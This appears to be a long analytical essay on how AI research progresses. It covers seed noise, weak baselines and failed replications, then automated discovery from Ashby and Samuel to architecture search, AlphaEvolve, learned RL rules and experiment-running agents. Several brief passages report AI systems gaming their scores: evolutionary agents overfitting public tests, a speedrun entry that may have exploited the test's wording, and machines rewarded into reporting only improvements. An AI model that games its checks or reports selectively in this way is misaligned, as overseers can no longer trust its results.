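A benchmark that requires a minimum improvement can still credit useless changes. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites an independent study of a fast-training benchmark with such a requirement. Based on 693 runs of unchanged code, the study estimated that a check with one seed would credit about one useless change in seven.

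The same thing can happen without any one team testing 20 ideas. If 20 teams each try one useless change and only the luckiest team publishes, readers see a single honest experiment with a good result. The failure comes from how the field shares its results, not from bad reasoning by that team. AI systems that reported only their successes would produce the same failure.

### What repetition costs

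Repeating the important comparisons would solve much of this, but training takes a lot of computing time. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), training one model with 1.2 billion weights took about 16 hours on a machine with eight AI chips. At that speed, a single comparison requiring 54 runs would occupy the machine for 36 days. A model with 3 billion weights took about three days on two machines, so the same comparison would take more than five months. Both models are tiny by the standards of leading companies.

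Most researchers therefore repeat their experiments less than would be ideal. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) says that repeating every variant at every size would take too much compute, and repeats the runs in one small setting instead. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that repetition with independent seeds is uncommon for models of up to a few billion weights. This is often a sensible choice, because the compute for a twentieth run of an old idea could be used for the first run of a new one.

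Long training runs may be less noisy, but hardly anyone can afford to repeat them. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), three repeated runs on a trillion tokens ended within 0.04% of one another in validation loss for one model and within 0.064% for another. At a loss of 2, that would be a spread of about 0.001, although three runs may well understate it.

Noise can also produce large, irregular differences between runs. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight runs of an ordinary recipe that differed only in their starting weights and data order. Five finished with losses between about 2.94 and 2.98. The other three went wrong and finished at about 3.07, 3.19 and 3.68. A researcher who ran the baseline once and got one of those three could have mistaken almost any change for an improvement.

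### Weak baselines

Even without noise, a comparison can be unfair. The usual optimiser for language models is AdamW, and *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine groups of settings that researchers should tune before claiming to have beaten it. They include the learning rate, how gradually it rises at the start, the batch size and the numerical precision. Three values for each of nine settings would make 19,683 combinations. Tuning each setting separately takes far fewer runs but is less reliable, because the best value of one often depends on the others.

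Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, re-tested the field's claims with this in mind. Various papers had reported that new optimisers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues compared ten of the alternatives with AdamW on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, using between one and eight times the conventional amount of data, which is about 20 tokens per weight. For each optimiser they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and went round again until nothing helped. They did this in full only for the smaller models. For the larger ones they re-tuned just the settings that mattered most, and finally extrapolated from the trend. They defined the speedup as

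speedup = tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss ÷ tokens the new optimiser needs

No optimiser reached a speedup of more than about 1.4. The best were "matrix-based", meaning they adjust a whole table of weights together instead of each weight separately. Their speedup shrank as the models grew, to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion weights. At that size it made no difference to scores on standard tests, where models trained with AdamW averaged 67.15 and those trained with Muon, a leading alternative, averaged 66.98.

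The main problem was a poorly tuned baseline. Many papers had copied a recipe with a poor learning rate, and correcting this one setting made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model, a gain as large as most of those the papers claimed. Soap, another optimiser, was one of the few compared against a separately tuned AdamW, and its claimed speedup of 1.4 times was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. A fair test also needs different settings for each optimiser. The best weight decay, which keeps weights from growing too large, was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for a similar optimiser called Lion. Stopping early can mislead too, because the loss curves sometimes cross near the end of training.

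It is less clear that the new optimisers lose their advantage on larger models. Qiu and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had not adjusted the settings properly as the models grew. They worked out how the learning rate and weight decay should change with a model's dimensions, and found that Muon and two other matrix-based optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. The advantage quickly disappeared when the settings were adjusted incorrectly.

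Wen and colleagues adjusted their settings for the largest models by extrapolation, but they checked it with a full search only for AdamW. If the extrapolation was less accurate for Muon, their figure of 1.1 is too low. The two studies also used different amounts of data, which may explain part of the gap. Developers have since used Muon to train models with a trillion weights, so they seem to think it is worth using at large scale. Still, two careful groups disagreed about how to set a few numbers, and so reached different conclusions about whether a gain survives a tenfold increase in size.

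### Changes to the transformer

Researchers have also proposed many changes to the transformer itself. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues, a team mostly from Google, rebuilt more than 40 of these changes in one codebase. They gave nearly all of them the same settings as a standard model with 223 million weights, and kept either the number of weights or the amount of computation about equal. They tested the models on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation. To measure seed noise, they trained every version five times for an eighth of the full training length.

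Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement, which surprised the team. After the short runs, the standard model had a loss of 2.182, with a standard deviation of 0.005. One well-known change to the function inside each layer lowered the loss only to 2.179, which is within one standard deviation, while another, SwiGLU, lowered it to 2.127, a clear improvement. Most of the successful changes were simple ones like SwiGLU, made the model larger or slower, or were originally developed in the same codebase.

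Narang and colleagues checked for mistakes in their versions of the methods by writing to the inventors of 12 of them. Six replied, and all confirmed that the code was correct. The team also checked whether different settings would help by trying 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. The best lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still well above the standard model's. They also thought a really useful change should work without much tuning.

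This last argument is not entirely convincing. The test favoured the standard model because the shared settings already suited it, and the work on optimisers shows that a real improvement may need its own settings. A single case study can't rule that out for 40 methods. But the result shows that someone who took a change from a paper and added it to a working system would probably have gained nothing.

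Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with 19 changes, nearly all from after the earlier study. They trained models with 1.2 billion weights and compared their average scores on 12 standard tests. Six of the changes looked better than the baseline. But if a researcher tests 19 useless changes, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 62%

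Zhao and colleagues therefore applied a stricter threshold, and only two changes passed. One of them failed at 3 billion weights, where training broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 with all three seeds they tried.

They concluded that most modifications still don't carry over, but their results with larger models were more encouraging. They retrained seven other promising changes at 3 billion weights, and all seven beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. Seed noise at the smaller size had been about 0.2 points. They ran the larger baseline only once, so an unlucky run could have made all seven changes look better than they were, but it would have had to be very unlucky. More likely, several of the gains were real and the strict threshold had screened them out. Such a threshold reduces false alarms, but it can also reject real improvements when there isn't the budget for more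 runs.

Results from the small models were much less reliable for predicting which change would help most. The change that performed best at 1.2 billion weights came sixth at 3 billion, and the one ranked seventh at the smaller size came first. Validation loss was also an imperfect guide to test scores. One change raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the scores by 16 points.

The two studies also show that human researchers eventually keep the changes that work, even though they publish many that don't. SwiGLU and a simpler method of keeping a layer's values in range both did well in 2021, and by 2026 both were part of the standard model that Zhao and colleagues used as their baseline. Keeping changes that work has made models much cheaper to train.

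### Two committees, the same papers

Expert reviewers are meant to catch weak results before publication. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, tested its reviewers' consistency in 2014 and again in 2021 by having two separate committees judge the same papers. According to the summary in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had run the process again.

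These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Two committees that each picked a quarter at random would have disagreed on 37.5% of the decisions, and each would have rejected three quarters of the other's choices. The real committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin.

Part of the explanation is surely lack of time. Colin Raffel, who worked on the 2021 transformer study, writes in *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse* (2026) that a good review would ideally involve rebuilding the method and repeating the experiments. Hardly any reviewer can do this, so most read the paper quickly and believe its claims. He suspects that coding agents could already repeat the experiments reasonably well. If so, they could improve reviewing by doing work that people skip, even if their judgement is no better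 than people's.

But repeating an experiment only shows whether the result is correct. Reviewers must also decide whether it is interesting, and two people can disagree about that without either being wrong. About half of the variation in the NeurIPS scores was subjective. The NeurIPS experiments therefore show that expert opinion is an unreliable measure of research quality, which is a problem for anyone who wants to train or test a machine on it, but they aren't evidence that the reviewers missed something a better mind would have seen.

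### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, made a broader criticism of human judgement in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that for 70 years AI researchers had repeatedly made the mistake of trying to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first and was satisfying, but progress eventually stalled, and simpler methods that could use more computing power overtook these programs. In chess, massive search beat programs built around human strategy. In Go, search combined with learning from self-play did the same. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed those based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

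If this history is right, it is probably the best evidence that human intuition about AI is biased, not just noisy. If it were only noisy, researchers would have overrated general methods about as often as they underrated them. The history also fits the evolutionary argument quite well. People can't directly observe how they recognise a face or a word, so their theories about it may be a poor basis for a program.

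However, Sutton chose his examples after the winners were known. He also agreed that hand-built methods worked better in the short term, and a researcher in 1975 could not use the computers of 2015. Someone who wanted a working speech recogniser within five years may have been right to choose a hand-built method. If researchers made a mistake, it was to underestimate how much cheaper computing would become and how much that would matter. Such a mistake about long-term trends may be easier to correct than a defect in how people think about intelligence.

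Another reply is that people invented the methods that won. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* argues that humans directly invented, understood and programmed all the famous learning algorithms. Its explanation is that the rules by which a program learns to label images are fairly simple, but testing a new set of rules takes a long, compute-intensive training run. This suits a designer who can reason about principles instead of running millions of trials. The finished image classifier is far too complicated to write by hand but quick to test, so it suits automatic search.

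This claim now has exceptions, including the optimizer Lion and a Transformer variant called the Evolved Transformer, which were both found by automated search. In later experiments, Wen and colleagues found that Lion roughly matched AdamW, and Narang and colleagues found that the Evolved Transformer had a slightly higher loss than the standard model. So the Bitter Lesson is evidence against putting human knowledge into machines, but it doesn't show that people are bad at inventing ways for machines to learn, and their record at that is rather impressive.

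### Difficulty in the problem and difficulty in the mind

All four problems also occur in fields other than AI research. Psychologists and cancer biologists have found that many published effects shrink or vanish when others repeat the work. Most drugs that look promising in mice fail in people, much as some AI results don't hold at larger scale. A large clinical trial can take years, and a plant breeder may get one experiment per growing season.

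In some ways, AI research is easier than biology. Its experiments are computer programs, which researchers can copy exactly, run overnight and record in full. When Zhao and colleagues retrained their baseline on a different make of chip, its average score changed from 0.4820 to 0.4821. Few biologists could move an experiment to another laboratory and get that close. AI researchers can also train a series of models of increasing size to see whether a gain is fading, whereas biologists have no series of animals leading smoothly from mice to people. If AI research is especially hard for humans, it is not because experiments are hard to repeat or because results are hard to test at increasing scale.

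AI systems would face these difficulties too. In the formula, the number of runs depends only on the noise and the size of the gain, so it is the same whoever does the experiment. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents working on a training benchmark used about 10,000 runs, and their results still had to pass a test for seed noise. A more intelligent researcher can lower the cost of an experiment only by finding a cheaper one that answers the same question.

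We can separate the two kinds of difficulty by imagining an ideal researcher with the same budget as a human team. This researcher would still be unsure about gains of 0.001 and sometimes be surprised by a larger model. But it would tune the baseline as carefully as the new method, count every variant it tried, and re-run the best one before announcing the result. Much of the gap between a claimed speedup of 2 and a measured one of 1.4 comes from skipping these steps.

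Researchers skip tuning baselines and reporting the spread across several runs because both are tedious and because journals and conferences reward a new method more than a strong baseline. Those failures have little to do with the limits of the human brain, since researchers understand why they should tune a baseline. Narang and colleagues recommended reporting the spread in 2021, and Zhao and colleagues were still asking for much the same thing five years later. A machine doesn't get bored, which should help, but it may learn to skip the same steps if its developers reward it for reporting improvements.

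Human judgment matters more in deciding what to test. Suppose 2 ideas in 20 are good, and testing one properly takes 27 runs. Testing all 20 takes 540 runs, not counting the baseline. A researcher who could narrow the list to four without losing the good ones would need only 108, with the same noise and the same chips. The re-tests suggest that people are not very good at this, since the inventors of those transformer changes believed in all of them and most did little. Whether anything could do much better depends on how much of an idea's success can be predicted before the experiment, which a list of failed ideas can't show.

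## How a program can find better methods than its designers

The argument that a program could find better methods than its designers is older than most AI research. Someone who can't predict which ideas will work can still find good ones by testing enough of them. A machine can do the same, so it might find methods its designers never considered, or considered and dismissed.

### Ashby's chess machine

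Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) suggested that a chess-playing computer might well defeat the person who programmed it. But a machine can win just by calculating more moves ahead, which is no more puzzling than a crane lifting more than the engineer who built it. In 1952 W. Ross Ashby asked the harder question of whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer through better strategy, so that it would still win if both sides looked equally far ahead.

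A chess program can find better methods than its designer, even when the designer writes the rules by which it chooses its moves. Those rules seem to limit it to playing the designer's own chess, perhaps faster and with fewer mistakes.

Ashby's solution was random variation. A source of noise can make the machine try moves and strategies that its designer would reject. The designer will be right about most of them but wrong about a few. If the machine keeps the changes that lead to wins and drops those that lead to losses, its play gradually comes to depend on results instead of the designer's opinions. The designer only has to recognise a win, which is much easier than knowing how to get one.

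The engineer Julian Bigelow objected that randomness adds no information, and he seems to be right. Random numbers have nothing to do with chess, and a machine could just as well work through the possible variations in alphabetical order. Ashby's homeostat, a device that restored its balance after a disturbance, drew its variations from a table of random numbers. The table gave about 300,000 combinations but no indication of which would work.

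The information comes from the games. Between equal players, a win or a loss provides one bit of information. The bit is noisy because the result does not always reflect how good the strategy was. Over many games, these bits add up to knowledge that the designer may not have. *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a collection of Ashby's papers with an editor's commentary, concludes that the machine's true designer is the human designer together with the environment that sends the machine information.

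One could extend Bigelow's point to a machine that learns chess by playing against itself. Everything it learns is already implied by what the designer put in, because nothing comes in from outside and the designer supplied the rules that determine who has won each game. But people don't know everything that is implied by what they know. Someone who understands multiplication still can't tell whether a given 1,000-digit number is prime without a computer. Similarly, an AI researcher has the code, the data and the random seed, which largely determine the final loss, but has to run the experiment to find out what the loss is.

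Ashby generalised the argument in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956, reprinted in the same collection). He thought people were wrong to admire geniuses for producing new ideas, because new ideas are easy to generate. He calculated that if one reads the turns of colliding air molecules as a code, every cubic centimetre of air spells out a particular short equation more than 100,000 times a second. The hard part is selection, and he argued that a small act of selection can set off a much larger one. Suppose a man decides which of two plumbers to ring, which is a one-bit choice. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a choice of log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits. In the same way, a designer can choose a test that can pick out an answer from far more possibilities than the designer could look through.

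Ashby saw, however, that this could take too long. If a solution has 1,000 parts with 100 options each, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and no conceivable machine could try them all. But if each part can be tested separately, 100,000 tests are enough, and at one test a second they take a little over a day. Whether selection is practical therefore depends largely on whether a partly correct solution scores better than a completely wrong one.

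### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, gave the first real demonstration. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reported that a computer could learn, in only 8 or 10 hours of play, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program.

The program judged a position by adding up its features:

value = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

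Each *f* measures something about the position, such as how freely the pieces can move, and each *w* is the weight the program gives it. Samuel supplied the rules, a sense of direction, and a list of features that he thought might matter. The list was incomplete and some of the features overlapped. He didn't supply the weights or even their signs, so the program had to learn whether each feature was good or bad. It did this by adjusting the weights as it played against a copy of itself.

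The mathematician Norbert Wiener thought learning programs of this kind refuted the idea that a machine can produce only what somebody has put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described the principle as finding the weights that best fit the games won, as opposed to those lost or drawn. An opponent's trick that worked early on might then fail later. People who had played against the checkers programs told him that the programs showed originality, both in their tactics and in how they weighted the features.

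It is less clear that Samuel's program answered Ashby's question, because the program also looked several moves ahead without making mistakes, and a win over Samuel could have come partly from that calculation. But learning to weight the features didn't make the computer any faster, so what the program gained from learning was closer to judgement.

The program could reweight the features on Samuel's list but could not create new ones. According to Wiener, existing checkers programs used the same strategy throughout the game, which made them clumsy when few pieces were left, and he suggested working out a separate policy for that stage. In another experiment, the program memorised positions, and with 53,000 stored it became a "better-than-average novice", strongest in the opening and the endgame. Outplaying Samuel was also a fairly low standard. Years later, *Some Studies in Machine Learning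 Using the Game of Checkers. II* described a greatly improved version that still could not outplay checkers masters.

### How many proposals, and how good a test

The same scheme works for AI methods as for checkers. Something proposes candidates, and a verifier scores them. If each proposal independently has a probability *p* of being good, the chance of at least one good proposal among *N* is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

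If one proposal in 100 is good, the chance that 300 proposals include at least one good one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. As a rule of thumb, reaching 95% takes about 3/*p* proposals, where *p* is the chance that any one proposal is good. A researcher whose ideas are good one time in five, but who has time to test only three of them, succeeds 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). So a proposer with far worse judgement can do better if it can test many more proposals.

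But the verifier also has to identify the good proposal. Suppose it passes every good proposal and a fraction *f* of the bad ones. The share of accepted proposals that are good is then

p / (p + f × (1 − p))

With *p* at 1% and *f* at 5%, about 17% of accepted proposals are good. Out of 300 proposals, the verifier accepts 3 good ones and about 15 bad ones. If good ideas were a hundred times rarer, only about one accepted proposal in 500 would be good.

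The remedy depends on why the bad proposals pass. If they pass because of seed noise, repeating the test with new seeds helps. A second test with the same error rate would leave all 3 good proposals and, on average, less than one bad one, so about 80% of the survivors would be good. If they pass because the verifier has a flaw, such as a bug that makes a program look faster than it is, repeating the test doesn't help, because the same bad proposals pass every time.

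The 300 tests also have to be short enough to be practical. At one second each, they take five minutes. If each test takes 16 hours because it trains a 1.2-billion-weight model like those in Zhao and colleagues' re-test of transformer changes, the search takes one machine 200 days.

The calculation so far treats each proposal as a fresh start. Suppose an improvement requires five separate changes, and one proposal in 100 is right for each change. The probability of getting all five right at once is one in ten billion. But if each change raises the score a little by itself, a program that keeps every gain and builds on it needs about 500 tests on average. This is Ashby's argument about separate parts again, and it fails, as before, if the five changes help only in combination, because the first four then look useless.

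### Searching for architectures

In the late 2010s many researchers tried to automate neural network design with *neural architecture search*. The program picks an architecture, trains it, measures its accuracy on data kept out of training, and uses the result to decide what to try next. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides the method into a search space (the architectures the program may choose from), a search method, and a way of evaluating each candidate. The earliest systems trained every candidate in full, which took thousands of GPU-days (days of work by a single chip). Later systems avoided most of this computation by stopping weak candidates early or sharing one set of weights among many architectures, but they scored candidates less accurately.

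The search space was usually much smaller than the set of all possible neural networks. People typically fixed the overall plan, which was a small block repeated many times, and the program chose only what happened inside the block. In a popular search space called DARTS, the program picked one of eight operations for each connection.

Li and Talwalkar compared the specialised search methods with a much simpler one that drew architectures at random and stopped training the weak ones early. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures, random search reached an error of 2.85%, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading method. The best methods still beat random search, but by much less than earlier papers had suggested.

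*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) used an even weaker baseline. It compared eight search methods with the average of a few architectures drawn at random from the same space and trained in the same way, with no selection among them. Across five image datasets, the search method did worse than the random average in 13 of the 40 comparisons.

To see why, they trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space. The mean accuracy was 97.03%, the worst was 96.18% and the best was 97.56%. So picking the best of the 214 would have gained only about half a percentage point, on average, over picking one at random. Changing the training procedure, which people had designed, made a difference of more than three points.

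These results are consistent with Ashby's argument, since random proposals plus a test are his machine in its simplest form. The experiments show that the more sophisticated search methods added little, and that most of the good design was already in the space before the search started. As the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) explains, *k* random trials will on average find an architecture in the top 100/*k* per cent of the space, which is excellent if nearly everything in the space is good. In large and varied spaces, random search does poorly. The people who design the space face a trade-off, because in a narrow space the program will easily find something good but can hardly find anything new.

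*Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still states that random search often matches or beats more structured methods on the same budget, because performance usually depends on only a few of the settings.

### AlphaEvolve

Language models made it practical to search much larger spaces, because they propose changes that are far more likely to work than random ones. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, described. Someone gives it a complete program, which may be very crude, marks the parts that it may change, and writes a function that scores the result. They can also add background, such as equations or relevant papers. The system then repeats four steps:

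1. Prompt. The software takes a program from its archive, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts their code and scores into a prompt.
2. Proposed code change. A language model reads the prompt and writes a change, usually as lines to find and lines to put in their place. In 2025 a fast version of Google's Gemini wrote many of these, and a stronger, slower version contributed occasional better ones.
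3. Automatic test. The software applies the change and runs the scoring function. Easy tests come first, so that most bad programs fail cheaply. A full evaluation can take about 100 hours of computing.
4. Archive. The new program goes into the archive with its scores. The archive keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, since an approach that is behind now may lead somewhere later.

An earlier DeepMind system, FunSearch, used smaller models and needed millions of proposals, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. The tasks differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it fits the rule that the number of proposals needed is roughly 3/*p*. A model trained on a great deal of code makes fewer hopeless suggestions, which raises *p*.

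One of AlphaEvolve's gains was in a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. Google uses this kernel to multiply matrices when training Gemini, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for cutting the matrices into pieces. It scored each rule by the kernel's running time on real chips. Novikov and colleagues used half of the matrix shapes that came up in practice for the search and the other half to check the result. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did, and finding it took days of automated experiments instead of months of engineering. The faster kernel cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about 5% of the training time, so no speedup of the kernel could have saved more than that.

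Another gain was in scheduling, the assignment of jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while it still has processor time to spare, that processor time goes to waste. AlphaEvolve produced this formula for ranking the available machines:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory. The last two terms are smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the formula favours machines on which the job would use equal shares of both. Google tested the formula in a simulator on past workloads, then on recent ones that the search had not used, and then introduced it everywhere. It recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. An engineer can understand the formula in a few minutes, which was one reason Google chose this approach over a neural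 network.

AlphaEvolve also made FlashAttention, a kernel for one of the main operations in a transformer, 32% faster in one configuration. Human experts confirmed the new code was correct for every possible input. AlphaEvolve simplified a chip circuit too, but this was less impressive because Google's ordinary design tools independently found the same improvement at a later stage.

AlphaEvolve's most famous result was a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, the first improvement for such matrices in 56 years. It found the method after making 15 successive changes to a search program, which would have been nearly impossible to guess all at once. When Novikov and colleagues switched off the archive and kept asking for improvements to the original program, the results were clearly worse.

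But these systems don't always build long chains of ideas. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four similar systems, each with 100 rounds of proposals. The best program was typically only four to six changes away from the starting one, and most rounds led to dead ends. The most common change was adjusting numbers in the code, although changes to the program's structure were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted.

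Some of the runs also had a flawed verifier. On programming-contest problems, Pelleriti and colleagues re-scored the programs on private tests that the search had not used. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems checked, adapting to the public tests in ways that didn't carry over to the private ones. In one case the public score rose while the private rating fell by 1,610 points.

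Google says the human defines "what" and AlphaEvolve figures out "how". In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, some experts spent many months on the "what", discovering which constraints and scores would guide the system to valid solutions. That work is research too, and arguably the harder part. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), on a method for computing with encrypted data, also describes a programmer starting the process by supplying expert instructions, initial code and an evaluator.

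The loop is not especially hard to copy. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

### A learning rule that nobody wrote

AlphaEvolve's gains for AI came mostly from running existing methods faster. In *Nature*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) automated work closer to the centre of AI research by having a program discover a rule for reinforcement learning.

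The agents here are game-playing programs, not language models with tools. An update rule turns the rewards they receive into changes to their weights. People normally write this rule as equations, after much trial and error, but Oh and colleagues used a neural network instead. Its weights were random at first, so the rule was useless. The researchers had a large population of agents learn by this rule, each in its own environment, and measured how well the agents did. They then adjusted the network so that agents learning from it would do better, and repeated this many times.

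In a simplified form, the method uses two updates. If *w* stands for an agent's weights and *m* for the weights of the network that serves as the rule, then

w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

m ← m + β × ∂R/∂m

*L* is the error that the agent tries to reduce, and *R* is the reward that the agents earn after learning. The constants η and β set the step sizes. The first line is ordinary training, except that the network defines the error. The second line improves the network by calculating how a small change to it would affect the agents' later rewards.

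This is more efficient than making 300 blind proposals, because each measurement also shows which way to change the rule. Ashby pointed out in 1956 that search is much faster when small changes to a design have small effects on the result, because the search can then move directly towards the best design. This is true of a rule made of adjustable numbers but usually not of code, where one wrong character can break the program.

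The team discovered a first version of the rule on 57 Atari games, then applied it unchanged to two collections of games that had not been used to discover it. The team discovered a second version using the Atari games and both collections, and tested both versions on three more games, including the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Across these benchmarks, the discovered rules beat or roughly matched the best human-designed rules, and they improved as the number and variety of training environments grew. The agents also learned to predict things that nobody had specified, such as whether a large reward was coming up.

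Progress here has been fairly quick. Five years earlier, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, discovered a rule using only toy environments. It worked on Atari games, but they described its performance only as "non-trivial". The later result is a stronger exception than Lion or the Evolved Transformer to the claim that people invented all the important learning algorithms.

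People still designed the method that discovered the rule, including the form of the network and the kinds of prediction it could use. They also chose the games and supplied enough computing power to run hundreds of agents in parallel. The tests were on games, which an agent can easily play again and again, so it is hard to tell how well the approach would work for training large language models. The rule is also difficult to read, because it consists of a network's weights. Google DeepMind has also used AlphaEvolve to search for learning rules written in ordinary code. According to a summary of *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, AlphaEvolve found a rule for games with hidden information that outperformed the best existing methods.

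### Newer results

*AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind's account of the system's first year, reports what may be the largest recent gain in AI training from a system of this kind. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers while also improving the model's quality. This gain is much larger than the 1% saving on Gemini, but Klarna probably had more room for improvement. Gemini's developers had already worked hard on efficiency, whereas a company with a less polished recipe may still have easy improvements to make, such as correcting a poor learning rate, as Wen and colleagues did for AdamW. The announcement gives no details of Klarna's baseline, so the doubling shows that the system is useful but not that it found more than a good specialist would have.

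Public competitions offer a stricter comparison, because many skilled people have already tried to win them. In one, entrants train a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as fast as possible on a single chip. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a 2026 review by the evaluation group METR, reports that the latest acknowledged record belongs to an AI system from the company Hiverge, which cut the previous time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, to roughly 2 seconds. A later claim of 1.828 seconds has not been acknowledged, and there are doubts about whether the program met the intent of the test or just exploited its wording.

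In January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported new best results on all five optimisation problems they had attempted, using a simple model and very little computing. In its review, METR expected a method that needed so little computing to speed up progress in general. But as of August 2026, the public records for seven long-running problems, including CIFAR-10 training, chess software and data compression, showed no clear acceleration. METR called this "somewhat of a puzzle". AI companies may be keeping their best discoveries to themselves, or people may have spent much less on this kind of search than on others, such as the search for security flaws, where discoveries did accelerate sharply. Setting up a good search for each new problem may also still take a lot of skilled work.

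### When the search beats its builders

For a program to beat its builders, a "good" proposal has to be one that is better than anything they already have. If one test costs *c*, a search with a 95% chance of finding such a proposal costs about

3c / p

and its results can be trusted only if *f*, the share of bad proposals that pass, is well below *p*. The search therefore needs proposals that are good often enough, tests that are cheap enough, and a score that is hard to raise by accident or by cheating.

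In every case above, people influenced these quantities through what they supplied:

| System | What the program could change | Score | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers program | The weights of the features Samuel listed | Success in games | 8 to 10 hours of play |
| Architecture search | Operations inside a fixed overall plan | Accuracy on held-out data | Thousands of GPU-days at first, later only a few |
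| AlphaEvolve's kernel rule | How to cut matrices into pieces | Running time on Google's chips | Days of automated experiments |
| Oh and colleagues' learning rule | The weights of the network that serves as the rule | Rewards in games | Hundreds of agents at once |

Restricting what the program can change is one way to keep *f* low. AlphaEvolve could alter how the kernel cut up the matrices but not the multiplication itself, so every proposal gave the right answer and only its speed needed testing. Its scheduling formula could rank only machines that Google's system had already found able to run the job. These restrictions made the search safe but ruled out any improvement from changing the multiplication or rethinking how Google schedules jobs. The spaces used in architecture search were too restricted, because almost nothing in them was much better than the average.

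People can also make *p* larger by choosing a problem with much room for improvement. The kernel rule was a good choice because it depends on tedious details of the chip and the surrounding software, and an engineer writing such a rule by hand has time to try only a few versions. A problem on which experts have already run thousands of careful tests usually leaves less for a machine to find.

The cost of a test probably matters most for the rest of AI research. With 300 tests, a machine proposer that is right once in 100 times does much better than the researcher who is right once in five but can test only three ideas. If both can run only three tests, the machine's chance of success falls to 3%, while the researcher's is still 49%. Researchers choosing what to try in the largest training runs are in roughly this position. Ashby's remedy for slow searches was to search in a faster model of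 the real thing, as engineers do with pilot plants. AI researchers do this whenever they experiment on small networks. But the small network is then the verifier for the large one, so a gain that shrinks or vanishes at larger scale is a false pass, and repeating the test at the smaller scale won't catch it.

None of these systems chose its own problem. The review of discovery rates notes that even when someone with no expertise asks a model for a discovery in general terms, expert knowledge may have gone into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer. Researchers could try to automate the choice of problem by the same method, using a program that proposes scores to aim for and tests which lead to useful results. Oh and colleagues did something like this when they had a network determine what the agents should treat as an error. It worked because the games already had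 rewards that the researchers could use to judge the network's output.

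## AI agents that run experiments to raise a fixed score

In a system like AlphaEvolve, fixed software runs the search and the language model only suggests changes to the code. An agent can run the search itself. It edits the code, starts a training run, reads the results and decides what to try next, sometimes for days at a time. When experts have already tried to improve the same score, such as the time needed to train a model to a given loss, their result is a standard for judging the agent's.

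### Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released a simple system of this kind in March 2026 under the name autoresearch. It consists of 630 lines of code for training a small language model and a plain text file of instructions for an agent. VentureBeat, a technology news site, describes the loop that the agent repeats:

1. Read the training code and think of a change, such as a different learning rate or number of layers.
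2. Edit the code.
3. Train the model for a fixed time, typically five minutes on one chip.
4. Compare the validation loss with the best so far. If it is lower, keep the change, and if not, restore the old code.

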